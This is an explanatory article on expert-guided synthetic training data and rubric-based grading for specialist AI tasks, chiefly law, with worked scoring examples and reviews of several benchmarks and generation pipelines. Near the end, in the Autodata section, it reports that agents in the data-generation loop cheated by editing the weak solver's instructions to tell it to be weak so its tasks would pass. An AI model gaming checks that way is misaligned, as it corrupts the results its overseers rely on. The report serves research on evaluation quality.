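# Expert-guided synthetic data and rubric-based grading for specialist AI tasks

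## What are expert-guided synthetic data and rubric-based grading?

Expert-guided synthetic data and rubric-based grading are two ways of using specialists' judgement to train and test AI language models. Synthetic data are training or test tasks, answers or grading criteria that a model writes, rather than ones collected from people. They are expert-guided when a specialist in the field, such as a practising attorney or a physician, steers what the model writes. In rubric-based grading, a person or a model checks an answer against a list of criteria, the rubric, and adds up the points. Developers rely on both mainly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where much of the work cannot be checked by a program. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can often compare a final number with the right one, and in software it can run the code.

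### A task without an answer key

One legal task is to go through a company's main services agreement and find the clauses that take effect when the company gets a new owner (a "change of control"). It is one of 30 tasks that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, took from the private test collection of Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms.

A competent memo might point to one clause that lets the customer terminate after a sale and another that forbids the company to assign (transfer) the contract without consent. Otherwise, two good memos may have little wording in common. One lawyer goes through the agreement clause by clause, while another starts with the risk that could stop the deal. They can even reach different conclusions, because whether a merger counts as an assignment may depend on the clause's wording and the governing law, and sometimes either answer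 is defensible.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, defines an open-text answer as free prose that applies law to facts, for which no key can list every acceptable text. German examination law goes further and gives candidates the right not to have a solution marked wrong if it is defensible and they argue it consistently and with weighty reasons. A thinly argued solution may still earn fewer points.

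A reference answer is an example of a good solution, usually written by an expert. It helps a grader see what a good response contains, but it shows only one approach to the problem. A grader who follows it too closely will penalise responses that take another defensible approach.

### How criteria become a score

A rubric breaks the expected work into criteria, often questions with a yes-or-no answer. Some rubrics apply the same general criteria to every task. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law, grades every exam-style case on ten such dimensions, with 20 of 100 points for a correct result and 15 for applying the law to the facts. A task-specific rubric lists what the answer to one particular task must contain. For the change-of-control memo, a lawyer might write the five criteria below (the example is invented). The last two columns show the grading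 of a memo that misses the consent requirement and cites a clause that does not exist.

| Criterion | Points | Finding | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the customer's right to terminate after a change of control | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Identifies the consent requirement and discusses whether the deal is an assignment | 3 | no | 0 |
| States how the agreement defines a change of control | 2 | yes | 2 |
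| Recommends a next step for the client | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Cites a provision that is not in the agreement | −2 | yes | −2 |

Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) calculates the score by adding the positive and negative points and dividing by the positive points available, which gives this memo (4 + 2 + 1 − 2) / 10, or 50%. The criterion pass rate is the share of individual criteria that an answer satisfies. It is 60% for this memo, which satisfies three of five criteria and fails the last because of the invented clause. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which an answer satisfies every criterion, so this memo counts as a fail.

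Harvey interprets its score as the percentage of a lawyer-quality work product that the model completes. This percentage can overstate how useful the work is to a client. For example, a memo that scores 50% but omits a consent required for a sale is less than half as useful as a good memo, because the client could close the sale without that consent.

An automated grader is a language model that applies a rubric to an answer. It receives the task, the rubric, the answer and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a verdict on each criterion. Nagl recommends adding up the points with ordinary code because language models make mistakes in addition. The verdicts can also be wrong. The grader may reject the consent criterion when the memo discusses consent in an unexpected place (a false fail), or award the three points when the memo merely mentions the word "consent" (a false pass).

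### One rubric as test and as reward

A developer can use the same rubric to evaluate a model and to train it. Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Yang and colleagues describe rubrics as one of the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks whose answers can't be verified by a program. The other is pairwise comparison, in which a grader picks the better of two answers without fixed criteria.

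Because the same rubric is used for testing and training, a fault in it affects both. Suppose the lawyer had forgotten the consent requirement. A memo that overlooked the issue could still earn all seven remaining positive points, so the test would overstate the model's ability. Training on the rubric would give the model no reward for finding such clauses, and a later test with the same rubric would not reveal that gap.

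Synthetic data are used because experts' time is scarce. Nagl reports that each item of PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of practical legal tasks, took about three expert hours to build, including its rubric. At that rate, a thousand training tasks would take 3,000 hours. A model can draft agreements, questions and criteria far faster, while a lawyer decides which legal problems the documents should contain and rejects tasks that no client would bring. Whether the model's drafts keep what made the lawyer's own tasks useful has to be tested.

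### From multiple choice to rubrics

For years, most legal benchmarks used only questions with fixed answers. CaseHOLD (2021) posed multiple-choice questions, LexGLUE (2022) assembled seven English datasets with fixed labels, and LegalBench (2023) gathered 162 tasks, mostly short ones on US federal law. Such questions can be graded cheaply and exactly, but they measure a different skill from legal writing. In an experiment by Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz, cited by Nagl, law students worked with help from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4's help raised their multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays, so a multiple-choice test alone would have shown a large benefit for legal analysis.

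Where a model did produce longer text, researchers usually measured its overlap with a reference. ROUGE, the most common of these measures, counts the words and word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so that a synonym can count as a match. To judge such measures one needs a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. (It is blind to a constant gap: a grader who gives every answer three points too many can still reach a correlation of 1.)

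Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Legal Case Document Summarization*, tested overlap scores against the ratings of three law experts. Seven programs each summarised the same five Indian judgments, and the experts rated the 35 summaries from 0 to 5. Their overall ratings correlated with ROUGE at only 0.13 to 0.21, depending on the variant, and with BERTScore at 0.07. The experts rated the program DSDR highest, at an average of 3.9, although it scored just 0.27 on the ROUGE variant based on the longest shared sequence. BART-MCS scored 0.33 on that variant, but the experts rated it only 2.8.

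The sample is small, since each correlation is calculated from five documents at a time and then averaged over the seven programs. Agreement among the experts was only 0.525, which limits how well any measure could have matched them.

Overlap with a reference answer does sometimes track human grades. On 45 solutions to German exam cases, Nagl and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 between overlap scores and the average human grade. They attribute this to the exam's format. German students learn to state the question, define the legal requirement, apply it to the facts and conclude, citing the same statutes as they go, so good answers resemble the reference in wording. The human graders had also worked from that reference. A change-of-control memo has no such template, and free legal prose can have high overlap despite serious faults. In a test that Nagl and colleagues cite, on analyses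 of US case law, the model with the highest ROUGE score also produced unsupported citations at the highest rate.

Harvey adopted rubrics early. When it announced BigLaw Bench in August 2024, it argued that multiple-choice questions cannot grade the work lawyers bill for, such as assessing risk or drafting documents. Its lawyers wrote a separate rubric for each task. According to Nagl's review, the leading legal benchmarks adopted the same basic design from 2025 on, with experts writing or seeding a rubric for each task and an automated grader applying it. PLawBench has about 12,500 expert-written criteria. Legal Research Bench, a US benchmark from 2026, has yes-or-no criteria written by attorneys for 413 research questions. In medicine, OpenAI's HealthBench began using physicians' rubrics to grade answers in 2025.

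The tasks have since grown longer. In May 2026 Harvey released a benchmark for AI agents, which are systems that work through many steps on their own. Harvey argued that it was needed because LegalBench, the Swiss exam benchmark LEXam and its own BigLaw Bench had graded only short exercises, such as answering a question about a contract.

### How far human graders disagree

A rubric score stands in for an expert's opinion, and legal experts often disagree about the same answer. Two further statistics measure how closely graders agree. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories, such as pass and fail, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Two graders who each pass 80% of criteria would agree 68% of the time by chance, so if they actually agree 84% of the time, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The intraclass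 correlation is the share of variation in the grades that comes from differences between the answers rather than differences between the graders or random error.

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, reported the classic figure for how reliably professors grade essays. Sixteen US law schools used the same one-hour question in their contract law finals. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation for a single professor was 0.58, while the average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

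Klein and Hart called this high agreement, and for the panel it was. But some of their other results make it unclear what the professors were agreeing on. The average grade correlated at 0.56 with the length of the answer and at 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting. Two laymen also graded the papers, and their average grade correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average.

Almost six decades later, the German figure is close to the American one. In BenGER, three graders scored each of the 45 solutions without knowing whether a student, a student with AI help or a model had written it. Reliability was 0.63 for a single grader and 0.84 for the average of three. The highest and lowest scores for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points on the 100-point scale. The graders were roughly at the level of Germany's first state law examination, so these results may not apply to senior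 practitioners.

Clemens Hufeld found a similar spread in 2024 with 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam. Each script was marked by 15 or 16 graders, who had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The best and worst grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass.

Written criteria reduce these differences between graders but don't eliminate them. In another German mock exam that Nagl reviews, the spread was 5.25 points among graders without a point scheme and 2.94 points among graders with one. Even on the yes-or-no criteria of Legal Research Bench, agreement between attorneys had a kappa of only 0.64.

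A panel is more reliable than a single grader because individual errors partly cancel when scores are averaged. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders' scores has reliability k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r). With r = 0.58 and sixteen professors this gives 0.96, and with r = 0.63 and three graders it gives 0.84, as in the two studies.

The same theory limits how closely any automated grader can agree with people. If human errors are independent, even a flawless grader's correlation with human grades cannot exceed the square root of those grades' reliability. On the German figures, this limit is about 0.79 against one person's grades and about 0.92 against the average of three people's. A correlation of 0.75 would therefore be close to the best possible result against one person, but would leave clear room for improvement against the average of three.

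## How do experts steer the making of synthetic training data?

Experts can steer a model that writes training tasks, even if they write few tasks themselves. Suppose a lawyer wants a thousand tasks like the change-of-control memo. The table below, again with invented details, shows where she can apply her judgement.

| Entry point | What the lawyer does | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Chooses agreements from real company sales | Client contracts are confidential, and public ones may be untypical |
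| Seed tasks | Writes twenty tasks for the model to vary | Each takes hours, and a topic missing from all twenty may never appear |
| Taxonomy | Lists the clauses and deal structures that the set must cover | Takes days, and a forgotten branch produces no tasks |
| Instructions | Bars questions that name the relevant clause, and adds good and bad examples | Takes hours, but the model may not comply |
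| Filter criteria | Has a second model reject answers that the agreement does not support | Cheap, but the second model may share the first one's mistakes |
| Review and repair | Reads the drafts and corrects the law | The cost grows with every task |

The lawyer can choose documents or write instructions for half a million tasks in about the same time as for a thousand. But reviewing half a million drafts would take her more than a working life, even at 15 minutes each. Developers therefore tend to have another model check the drafts, in which case no qualified person checks whether the answers are right.

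### The price of expert-written tasks

A Russian benchmark written by specialists gives an idea of how much time and money machine-written prompts can save. For *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) had panels of specialists in law, business, science, journalism and other fields write the 2,100 prompts of POLLUX, a test of how well models write Russian. The specialists earned $10.73 an hour and took an average of two hours to write a prompt of up to 2,500 characters and two and a half hours for a longer one. That is $21 to $27 a prompt, or at least 4,200 hours and $45,000 for the set, before anyone grades an answer. Reviewers still sent back 16% of the first drafts because they did not fit the intended task or difficulty.

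An attorney in New York or Frankfurt costs far more than $10.73 an hour. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* that leading AI laboratories are still investing heavily in specialist data, and that dedicated "data foundries" have emerged to supply it.

Martynov and colleagues used a program to sort 181,000 real user prompts into 4,500 clusters, which they condensed into 35 types of task. Specialists then divided these types into 152 narrower tasks and wrote every prompt by hand. Makers of synthetic data roughly reverse these roles, with experts outlining the tasks and machines doing the writing.

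### Exam questions as seeds: SteuerLLM

SteuerLLM is a language model for German tax law. To train it, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *SteuerLLM*, started from about 1,800 real examination questions from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and multiplied them in a loop:

1. A small model turns a question into a search query, and a search engine fetches German tax-law pages from the web.
2. A program cuts the pages into passages, ranks them by how close their meaning is to the question, and fills the generator's input with the best matches until it has no room left.
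3. The generator, Mistral Large, answers the question from these passages. If they are insufficient it returns a fixed apology, and the program drops the question.
4. From each answered question's passages the generator writes three new questions on varied topics, and these go back to step 1.

If no question failed, five rounds of tripling would turn 1,800 questions into 655,200, counting the originals. The researchers also generated more questions from passages they had already used, and ended up with 605,717 question-answer pairs.

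Wind and colleagues then removed 120,625 of these pairs, about a fifth. Of those, 47,555 were exact duplicates or repeated a seed question, and 11,483 consisted only of the apology. The other 61,587 contained part of the apology or were based on fewer than three retrieved sources. They describe the remaining 485,092 pairs as validated, but none of these filters tests whether an answer is legally correct.

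Before generation began, professional tax advisers helped define 18 types of question, such as assigning income to a statutory category, putting the steps of a procedure in order, deriving accounting entries and finding the mistake in a calculation. Each type came with instructions and examples for the generator. The university's examiners contributed indirectly, through their old questions. The generation loop then ran without manual intervention.

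To measure the effect, Wind and colleagues compiled 115 questions from past exams at the same university and had GPT-4o grade the answers point by point. SteuerLLM scored 28%, compared with 20% for Mistral Small, the model from which it was built. DeepSeek-R1, a general model about 24 times as large, reached 39%, and students averaged between 54% and 63% depending on the subject. (The model scores are averages over resampled exams in which short questions count for too much. On the exam as set, SteuerLLM scored 33% and Mistral Small 23%.)

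It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the synthetic questions, because the researchers changed several things at once. They added eight layers to the network, then trained it on 6.3 billion tokens (word fragments) of German text and about 1.5 million question-answer pairs, three times as many as in the synthetic set. A version trained without the private part of the data had a resampled average of 23% and scored 30% on the original exam. It therefore kept most of the gain on the original exam, but less than half of the gain in the resampled average.

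The gain was also uneven. The score rose from 18% to 38% in corporate tax and from 29% to 41% in the fundamentals of tax law, but fell from 26% to 24% in income tax. Only 7,286 training pairs were devoted to income tax, which might explain the missing gain. But the test had just four income tax questions, so the result could easily be chance.

A more serious doubt is whether some test questions were also used as seeds. The seeds and the test questions come from the same university's exams, and Wind and colleagues do not say that they kept the 115 test questions out of the 1,800 seeds. The loop produces close variants of its seeds, and the filter removed only generated questions that repeated a seed exactly. If test questions were among the seeds, SteuerLLM was trained on close variants of them.

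### Generation from statutes alone

*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes no lawyer taking part in generating or filtering the data. The team, based mainly at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, had a model write questions and answers from the text of Germany's civil, criminal and social codes and its constitution. The prompts open by telling the model that it is a qualified German lawyer, but the expertise comes from the statutes and from what the model had already learned.

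They compared two recipes. The plain one uses a single prompt, with which GPT-4 produced 15,734 pairs. The graded one asks for questions at four levels of difficulty. Section 857 of the civil code, which provides that possession passes to the heir, shows the difference. The plain recipe yields the question of which provision governs the inheritability of possession. The graded recipe produces the following:

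- Level 1 asks what happens to a dead person's possession.
- Level 2 is phrased as a client would put it: a man who is his brother's sole heir wants to know whether he must wait for court proceedings before he can get at the belongings.
- Level 3 describes a case. A tenant has died, the heir is still travelling, and an acquaintance takes valuables from the flat, arguing that the heir does not possess them yet.
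- Level 4 combines several sections of the law in one scenario.

A reviewing model then received only the statute and the question-answer pairs. It had to reject a pair if the statute did not answer the question, if the answer went beyond the statute, or if the pair repeated another one. This cut the number of pairs from 31,777 to 23,905.

The reviewer rejected 17% of the pairs at level 1, 26% at level 2 and 37% at level 3, but accepted all 441 at level 4. Bashir and colleagues write that the rejections were concentrated in the two easier levels, which is true of the counts but not of the rates. Level 4 questions span several clauses, and the published review prompt has room for only one, so the lack of rejections there may mean that the check did not work.

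The researchers trained two small open models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), on each set. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to the open questions.

| Model and test | Before training | Plain data | Graded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, open questions on the civil code | 36.8% | 46.6% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 3, multiple choice on the civil code | 67.0% | 67.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1, open questions on the civil code | 39.2% | 37.6% | 59.2% |
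| Llama 3.1, open questions on legal web documents | 43.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |

Synthetic data can do harm, as the plain set lowered Llama's score on web documents by almost eight points. The graded set helped on every legal test, but it was also 50% larger than the plain set and was the only one that went through the reviewer. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the four levels from the effects of filtering and size.

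Gemma was tested on sections of the code for which the training set contained no questions, so training on question-answer pairs cannot have taught it those provisions directly. It probably learned how to answer such questions, by naming the provision and then applying it to the facts. The small gain on multiple choice, 8 points against 40, fits this explanation. On open questions about the civil code, the trained Gemma slightly outscored GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, which scored 74.7% with its reasoning set to the minimum. On the web documents, GPT-5 stayed far ahead, with 77.2% to Gemma's 54.5%.

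The rule that answers must rest on the statute alone keeps out invented law, but it also excludes some practical advice. The model answer to the brother's question is that he need not wait, since he has legal possession at once. A practising lawyer would probably add that a bank or landlord may still want proof that he is the heir.

### Taxonomies and weak generators

Seeds and statutes determine what a generator writes about, so anything they omit is likely to be missing from the data. A taxonomy addresses this problem by dividing a field into a tree of ever narrower topics, for instance from contract law to termination to termination after a change of control. A program then draws topics from all parts of the tree and has the generator write tasks on each.

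Simula, a system from Davidson and colleagues, most of them at Google, has a model build the tree itself. The model proposes the dimensions along which tasks should vary, and a person or another model accepts or rejects them. The first model then suggests subtopics several times, and a critic (the same model with different instructions) adds, merges and deletes branches. The model writes a detailed instruction for each draw from the tree and makes some of the instructions harder. It then produces the task, and the critic checks the result.

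The researchers compared such trees with six that experts had made. The model's trees covered 78% of the experts' entries for topics with no fixed classification, such as types of harm, and 74% for topics with an established one, such as species. A single prompt without the critic covered only about half. The model also found many relevant entries that the experts' trees lacked. A specialist might therefore achieve more per hour by checking a machine-made tree for missing branches than by building one from scratch, although Davidson and colleagues did not test that combination.

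The legal data gave weaker results despite its good coverage. Davidson and colleagues generated 512,000 items for each of several fields and used them to train a model with 4 billion parameters. One field was law, represented by LEXam, a set of multiple-choice questions from Swiss, EU and international law exams. The generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered only 57% of the real LEXam questions correctly. Its critic rejected 61% of the legal items, compared with 9% in school mathematics. In mathematics, training on the more complex items gave an accuracy 10 points higher than training on the simpler ones. In law, adding more items helped only when they were the simpler ones. The researchers suspect that the generator answered too many of the complex legal questions wrongly.

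Filtering can reduce this problem but rarely removes it. If a generator gets a share *a* of its answers right, and the critic accepts right answers with probability *p* and wrong ones with probability *q*, then the share of right answers among those accepted is

a·p / (a·p + (1 − a)·q).

Suppose a generator is right 57% of the time, and a critic accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones (the critic's rates are invented). The critic then rejects about 36% of the answers, and about one in five of those it accepts is wrong. Lowering *q*, the share of wrong answers accepted, is hard when the critic and generator are the same model, because the misunderstanding of the law that produced an error can also make it look correct. An expert who reads a sample of the accepted answers could at least estimate how many are wrong.

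### The case against hand-made criteria

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, object to expert steering on principle. They argue that criteria written for one field seldom suit another, and that an expert who revises them is guessing, because nobody can trace a change in the trained model's score to a particular criterion. Training on a question that looks excellent to a specialist can also fail to improve the model at all.

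Their alternative is to let the trained model's needs decide. For each source document, one model writes criteria for a good question and answer, and a second model writes a pair to match. (The researchers call the criteria rubrics, although these guide the writing of a task and do not grade an answer to it.) A formula then estimates how much the pair would help a third model, the one in training:

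influence(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ · cos(∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ)).

Here z is the new pair and z′ is a validation question that represents what the model should learn to answer. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the model's error on z′ grows fastest, and Γ is the direction that training on z would subtract from the model's parameters θ. If these directions are similar, the cosine is close to 1 and training on z should reduce the error on z′. The sum runs over stages of training, with each stage weighted by the learning rate η. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first model for criteria that lead to high-influence pairs and penalises it for pairs that fail basic checks of format, safety and triviality.

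When Fan and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 pairs, the average estimated influence of each subset explained a little over half of the variation in accuracy.

They tested the method in medicine, with source texts from medical literature and an 8-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they replaced influence with three general measures of quality, based for example on how educational, professional or readable a text is. Influence came first on four of six medical benchmarks. On the health questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, it led the best alternative by 57.0% to 53.2%, and on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, by 80.7% to 75.7%. It came second on HealthBench, the benchmark with physicians' rubrics, and on the biology and medicine questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

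The comparison shows that influence often beats generic notions of quality. It doesn't show whether influence would beat a specialist's criteria, because none of the three alternatives used criteria written by a physician. One of the four wins should also be discounted because Fan and colleagues used the test questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, as their validation questions and then reported their score on the same benchmark.

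The method also depends on expertise. No physician steered the generation, but people who knew medicine had written the 1,273 exam questions that defined what counted as useful. With only a random 100 of those questions, the trained model scored 69.5% on PubMedQA instead of 80.7%, and it did no better on MedQA than before training. A developer in a field without a public exam would have to pay experts to write such a set. If the questions are multiple-choice, the method will favour data that helps with multiple choice. On HealthBench, the model trained with influence scored 74.8%, well below the 87.7% scored by the maker's standard instruction-trained version.

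One result gives some support to the researchers' scepticism about data that merely look professional. A model they trained on ChatDoctor, a collection of 100,000 real clinical dialogues, had the best PubMedQA score of all, 85.4%, but its score on the MMLU-Pro health questions fell from 46.0% to 16.5%. Whether authentic material helps depends heavily on the task the model is being trained for.

Machine-made criteria also contain errors. In one published example, the source text is about medieval hospitals, but the criteria require an explanation of "how a type of game uses power", a mistake that a human reader would have quickly removed.

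### Defects that pass the filters

Outdated law is especially hard to catch automatically, because the answer was once correct and its source is genuine. Wind and colleagues required at least three retrieved documents for each answer, but three old web pages can all give a tax threshold that parliament has since changed, and the researchers describe no check that a page reflects the law in force. Including dates in the task helps. One of Bashir and colleagues' sample items concerns a rule protecting tenants who could not pay the rent due from April to June 2020 because of the pandemic. The answer states the period, so it remains true. Without the dates, a model would learn that tenants have a general right to withhold rent, which they do not.

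Obvious repetition is easier to detect. Exact duplicates and repeated seeds made up 8% of SteuerLLM's raw data. But rewordings pass an exact-match filter, and Bashir and colleagues' reviewer checked for repetition only among pairs from the same clause. Davidson and colleagues found that a model given the same requirements in separate requests writes increasingly similar instructions. They therefore had it write several at once and picked from these, or showed it its earlier attempts. On every dataset they tried, drawing on the whole taxonomy and varying the instructions for each topic worked better together than either alone.

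Another defect is a question that gives away its answer. Bashir and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping section numbers out of the questions at levels 2 to 4. But their level 4 example, about a separated couple, a creditor and an heir, ends by asking which provisions govern the transfer of possession, the presumption of ownership and the date for calculating accrued gains. A client would never list the issues like that, and identifying them is much of a lawyer's work. An instruction never to name the legal issue would be a simple remedy, but someone who knows the work has to think of it.

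Other generated questions make no sense without the source document. For *SynLexLM*, Upadhyay, Saravanakumar and Ismail (2025) had Gemini write 930 pairs from EU legal documents. One of their samples asks when "the event described in the document" took place, without naming the event or the document. Fan and colleagues forbid their generator to mention the source.

Synthetic and human-written tasks can differ in ways that are not apparent from reading them. Fan and colleagues found that synthetic questions could closely resemble real ones in meaning and still move the model's parameters in a different direction during training. In Davidson and colleagues' comparison, the synthetic sets almost always covered more of the taxonomy than the real benchmarks did. This wider coverage may not be an advantage, because a model drew up the taxonomy, and some of the topics missing from the real exams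 may be ones that no examiner would think worth asking about.

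## How is a synthetic task made neither too easy nor too hard to learn from?

A generated task can be realistic and legally correct but still teach a model nothing. If the change-of-control memo is so hard that every attempt scores zero, or so easy that every attempt earns full marks, reinforcement learning has no better attempt to reinforce. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write training tasks, therefore requires that the model in training solve a task sometimes but not always. Reading a draft rarely shows whether it meets this condition. Meta's Autodata system has two models attempt each draft and rewrites it until their scores suggest the task is useful for training.

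### Why eight equal scores teach nothing

Meta's researchers trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size to estimate what score to expect on a given task. GRPO does without this second model. It samples a group of answers to the same task and compares each score with the group's average:

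Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how widely they are spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. The table shows this calculation for four invented groups of eight memos, scored from 0 to 100.

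| Scores of the eight memos | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 | All 0 |
| All 90 | 90 | 0 | All 0 |
| 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40 | 25 | 11.2 | −1.34, −1.34, −0.45, −0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 1.34, 1.34 |
| Seven 0s and one 5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | −0.38 for each 0, 2.65 for the 5 |

In the first two groups, every memo's score equals the mean, so the model doesn't change, whether the eight memos are all excellent or all worthless. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) makes this point about rubric scores in particular. In the third group, the model learns to write more like the memos that scored 30 and 40, although none of them is good.

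The last group shows a weakness of dividing by the standard deviation. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) finds that a lone success gets disproportionate weight when answers are graded only as right or wrong. With rubric scores, a memo that scores 5 when the other seven score 0 gets the same advantage as one that scores 100, because the division removes the scale. If those 5 points come from a false pass, the model learns from the grader's mistake. A useful task therefore needs score differences between answers that are clearly larger than the grader's errors.

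Groups of answers with identical scores are common. If a model solves a right-or-wrong task with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight answers, that is less than 1% when the model succeeds half the time, but 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a small model attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times. For 51.4% of the problems, its answers were all wrong or all right. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives that right-or-wrong tasks give the strongest learning signal when the model succeeds half the time.

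Rubrics give partial credit, so exact ties between scores are rarer. But a model that knows almost nothing about an area of law will still score at or near zero every time.

Developers with a large pool of problems can choose better ones. Some filter the pool before training, and others generate answers first and discard any group of answers that all get the same result. Koyluoglu predicted during training which problems would currently give mixed results. This raised the model's accuracy on new problems from 37.5% to 42.9%, while choosing problems at random raised it to 41.6%. In law, where usable source documents and good questions are scarcer, a developer may prefer to repair an unsuitable task.

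### Autodata's loop

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) uses three models. Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, is the orchestrator that directs the loop, the challenger that writes the tasks, and the grader. Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, is the weak solver and the model that the tasks are meant to train. A 397-billion-parameter model from the same family is the strong solver. If the strong solver does well on a task and the weak one struggles, the task can probably be solved and leaves the weak solver something to learn.

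For questions about computer science, the loop runs as follows:

1. The challenger reads a research paper and writes some background, a question, a reference answer and a rubric of 10 to 15 weighted criteria.
2. A checking model rejects the draft if the background gives away the answer, if the question asks only for recall, or if the rubric is badly formed.
3. The weak solver answers three times from the background and question alone, and the grader scores each answer criterion by criterion.
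4. If the weak solver's scores are low enough, the strong solver also answers three times.
5. If the draft fails at any step, the orchestrator tells the challenger which earlier questions were too easy, which defeated the strong solver too, and which the checking model rejected. The challenger then writes an entirely new question from a different angle.
6. The loop ends when a question passes or the budget of steps runs out.

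One example in Meta's *Autodata*, an earlier blog post about the project, passed only in the sixth round. In that round, the weak solver averaged 48% on the example's 12 criteria and the strong solver averaged 93%.

### Computer science questions that were too easy

For comparison, Kulikov and colleagues also had Kimi write questions in a single pass, without feedback from solvers. The weak solver averaged 0.677 on these questions and the strong one 0.696. Such a small gap between models of very different sizes suggests that the questions required little more than general knowledge.

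The researchers therefore set a fixed acceptance rule. A question passes only if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages less than 0.5, and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. (The prompt they published differs. It lets the weak solver average up to 65%, but rejects a question if any of its attempts scores zero.)

On the questions that passed, the weak solver averaged 0.458 and the strong solver 0.772, a gap of 0.31. These questions took an average of 6.6 rounds each. Of the rounds that failed, 80% produced a question that was too easy, and 13% produced one that even the strong solver couldn't answer reliably. The challenger's first drafts usually asked for a high-level summary of the paper, while later drafts asked about particular steps of an algorithm or details of an experiment.

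The researchers then trained the 4B model separately on 1,300 questions of each kind and tested it on 100 new ones of each kind. Its score on the plain test questions rose from 0.630 to 0.727 with plain training data and to 0.774 with data from the loop. Its score on the harder test questions rose from 0.366 to 0.500 with plain data and to 0.632 with data from the loop. Training on hard questions thus helped with easier ones too. But Kimi wrote all the test questions and rubrics and graded all the answers, so some of the gain may come from the model learning Kimi's preferences.

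A large gap between solvers doesn't guarantee a good question. Kulikov and colleagues found that some questions depended on specific experimental figures from the paper that the solvers had not seen, and did not test reasoning that would carry over to other problems. They also caught agents in the loop cheating, for example by editing the weak solver's instructions to tell it to be weak, so they gave the agents less freedom.

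They also had a program revise the loop's prompts, and kept a revision if more of the resulting questions separated the two solvers. After 233 attempts, the share of questions that separated them had risen from 62% to 80%. One new rule treats a question as too easy if a solver could answer it without reading the paper. Since the solvers never see the paper, this rule could produce more of the questions about obscure figures that the researchers complained of. They report no training run on questions from the revised prompts, so it is unclear whether those questions train a better model.

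### Legal questions that were too hard

The legal tasks start from court opinions and other public legal documents. A model first extracts the facts, the legal issues and the court's holdings, and skips documents that don't yield a general principle. The challenger then invents a new client whose problem falls under the same principle, and writes the client's question and 15 to 25 criteria.

When written in a single pass, these questions were instead too hard for the weak solver. It averaged only 0.159, and on many questions four or all five of its attempts scored zero. The strong solver averaged 0.717. Most of these drafts would have passed the acceptance rule for computer science, because the weak score was low, the strong score was high and the gap was 0.56. A rule based only on averages and gaps can accept a task that the weak solver has no chance of learning from. The published prompt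 also requires that no attempt score zero, which would have excluded many of these drafts.

For law, the researchers replaced the thresholds with a written verdict from a reviewing model, again Kimi. It receives the result of every criterion for five weak and three strong answers and must explain what the pattern suggests, for instance whether training could narrow the gap or the weak solver lacks the necessary knowledge. It then rates the task's suitability for GRPO as high, medium or low, and either accepts the task or suggests a change. If the weak solver recites the same boilerplate in every attempt, the reviewer might suggest a question that requires applying the court's holding step by step. Its instructions are to request another round when in doubt and not to count a more lenient rubric as an improvement.

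| Legal tasks | Single pass | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's average | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Strong solver's average | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Standard deviation of the weak solver's scores on one task, in points | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| Average number of criteria | 18.6 | 17.3 |
| Average length of question, in characters | 1,569 | 900 |

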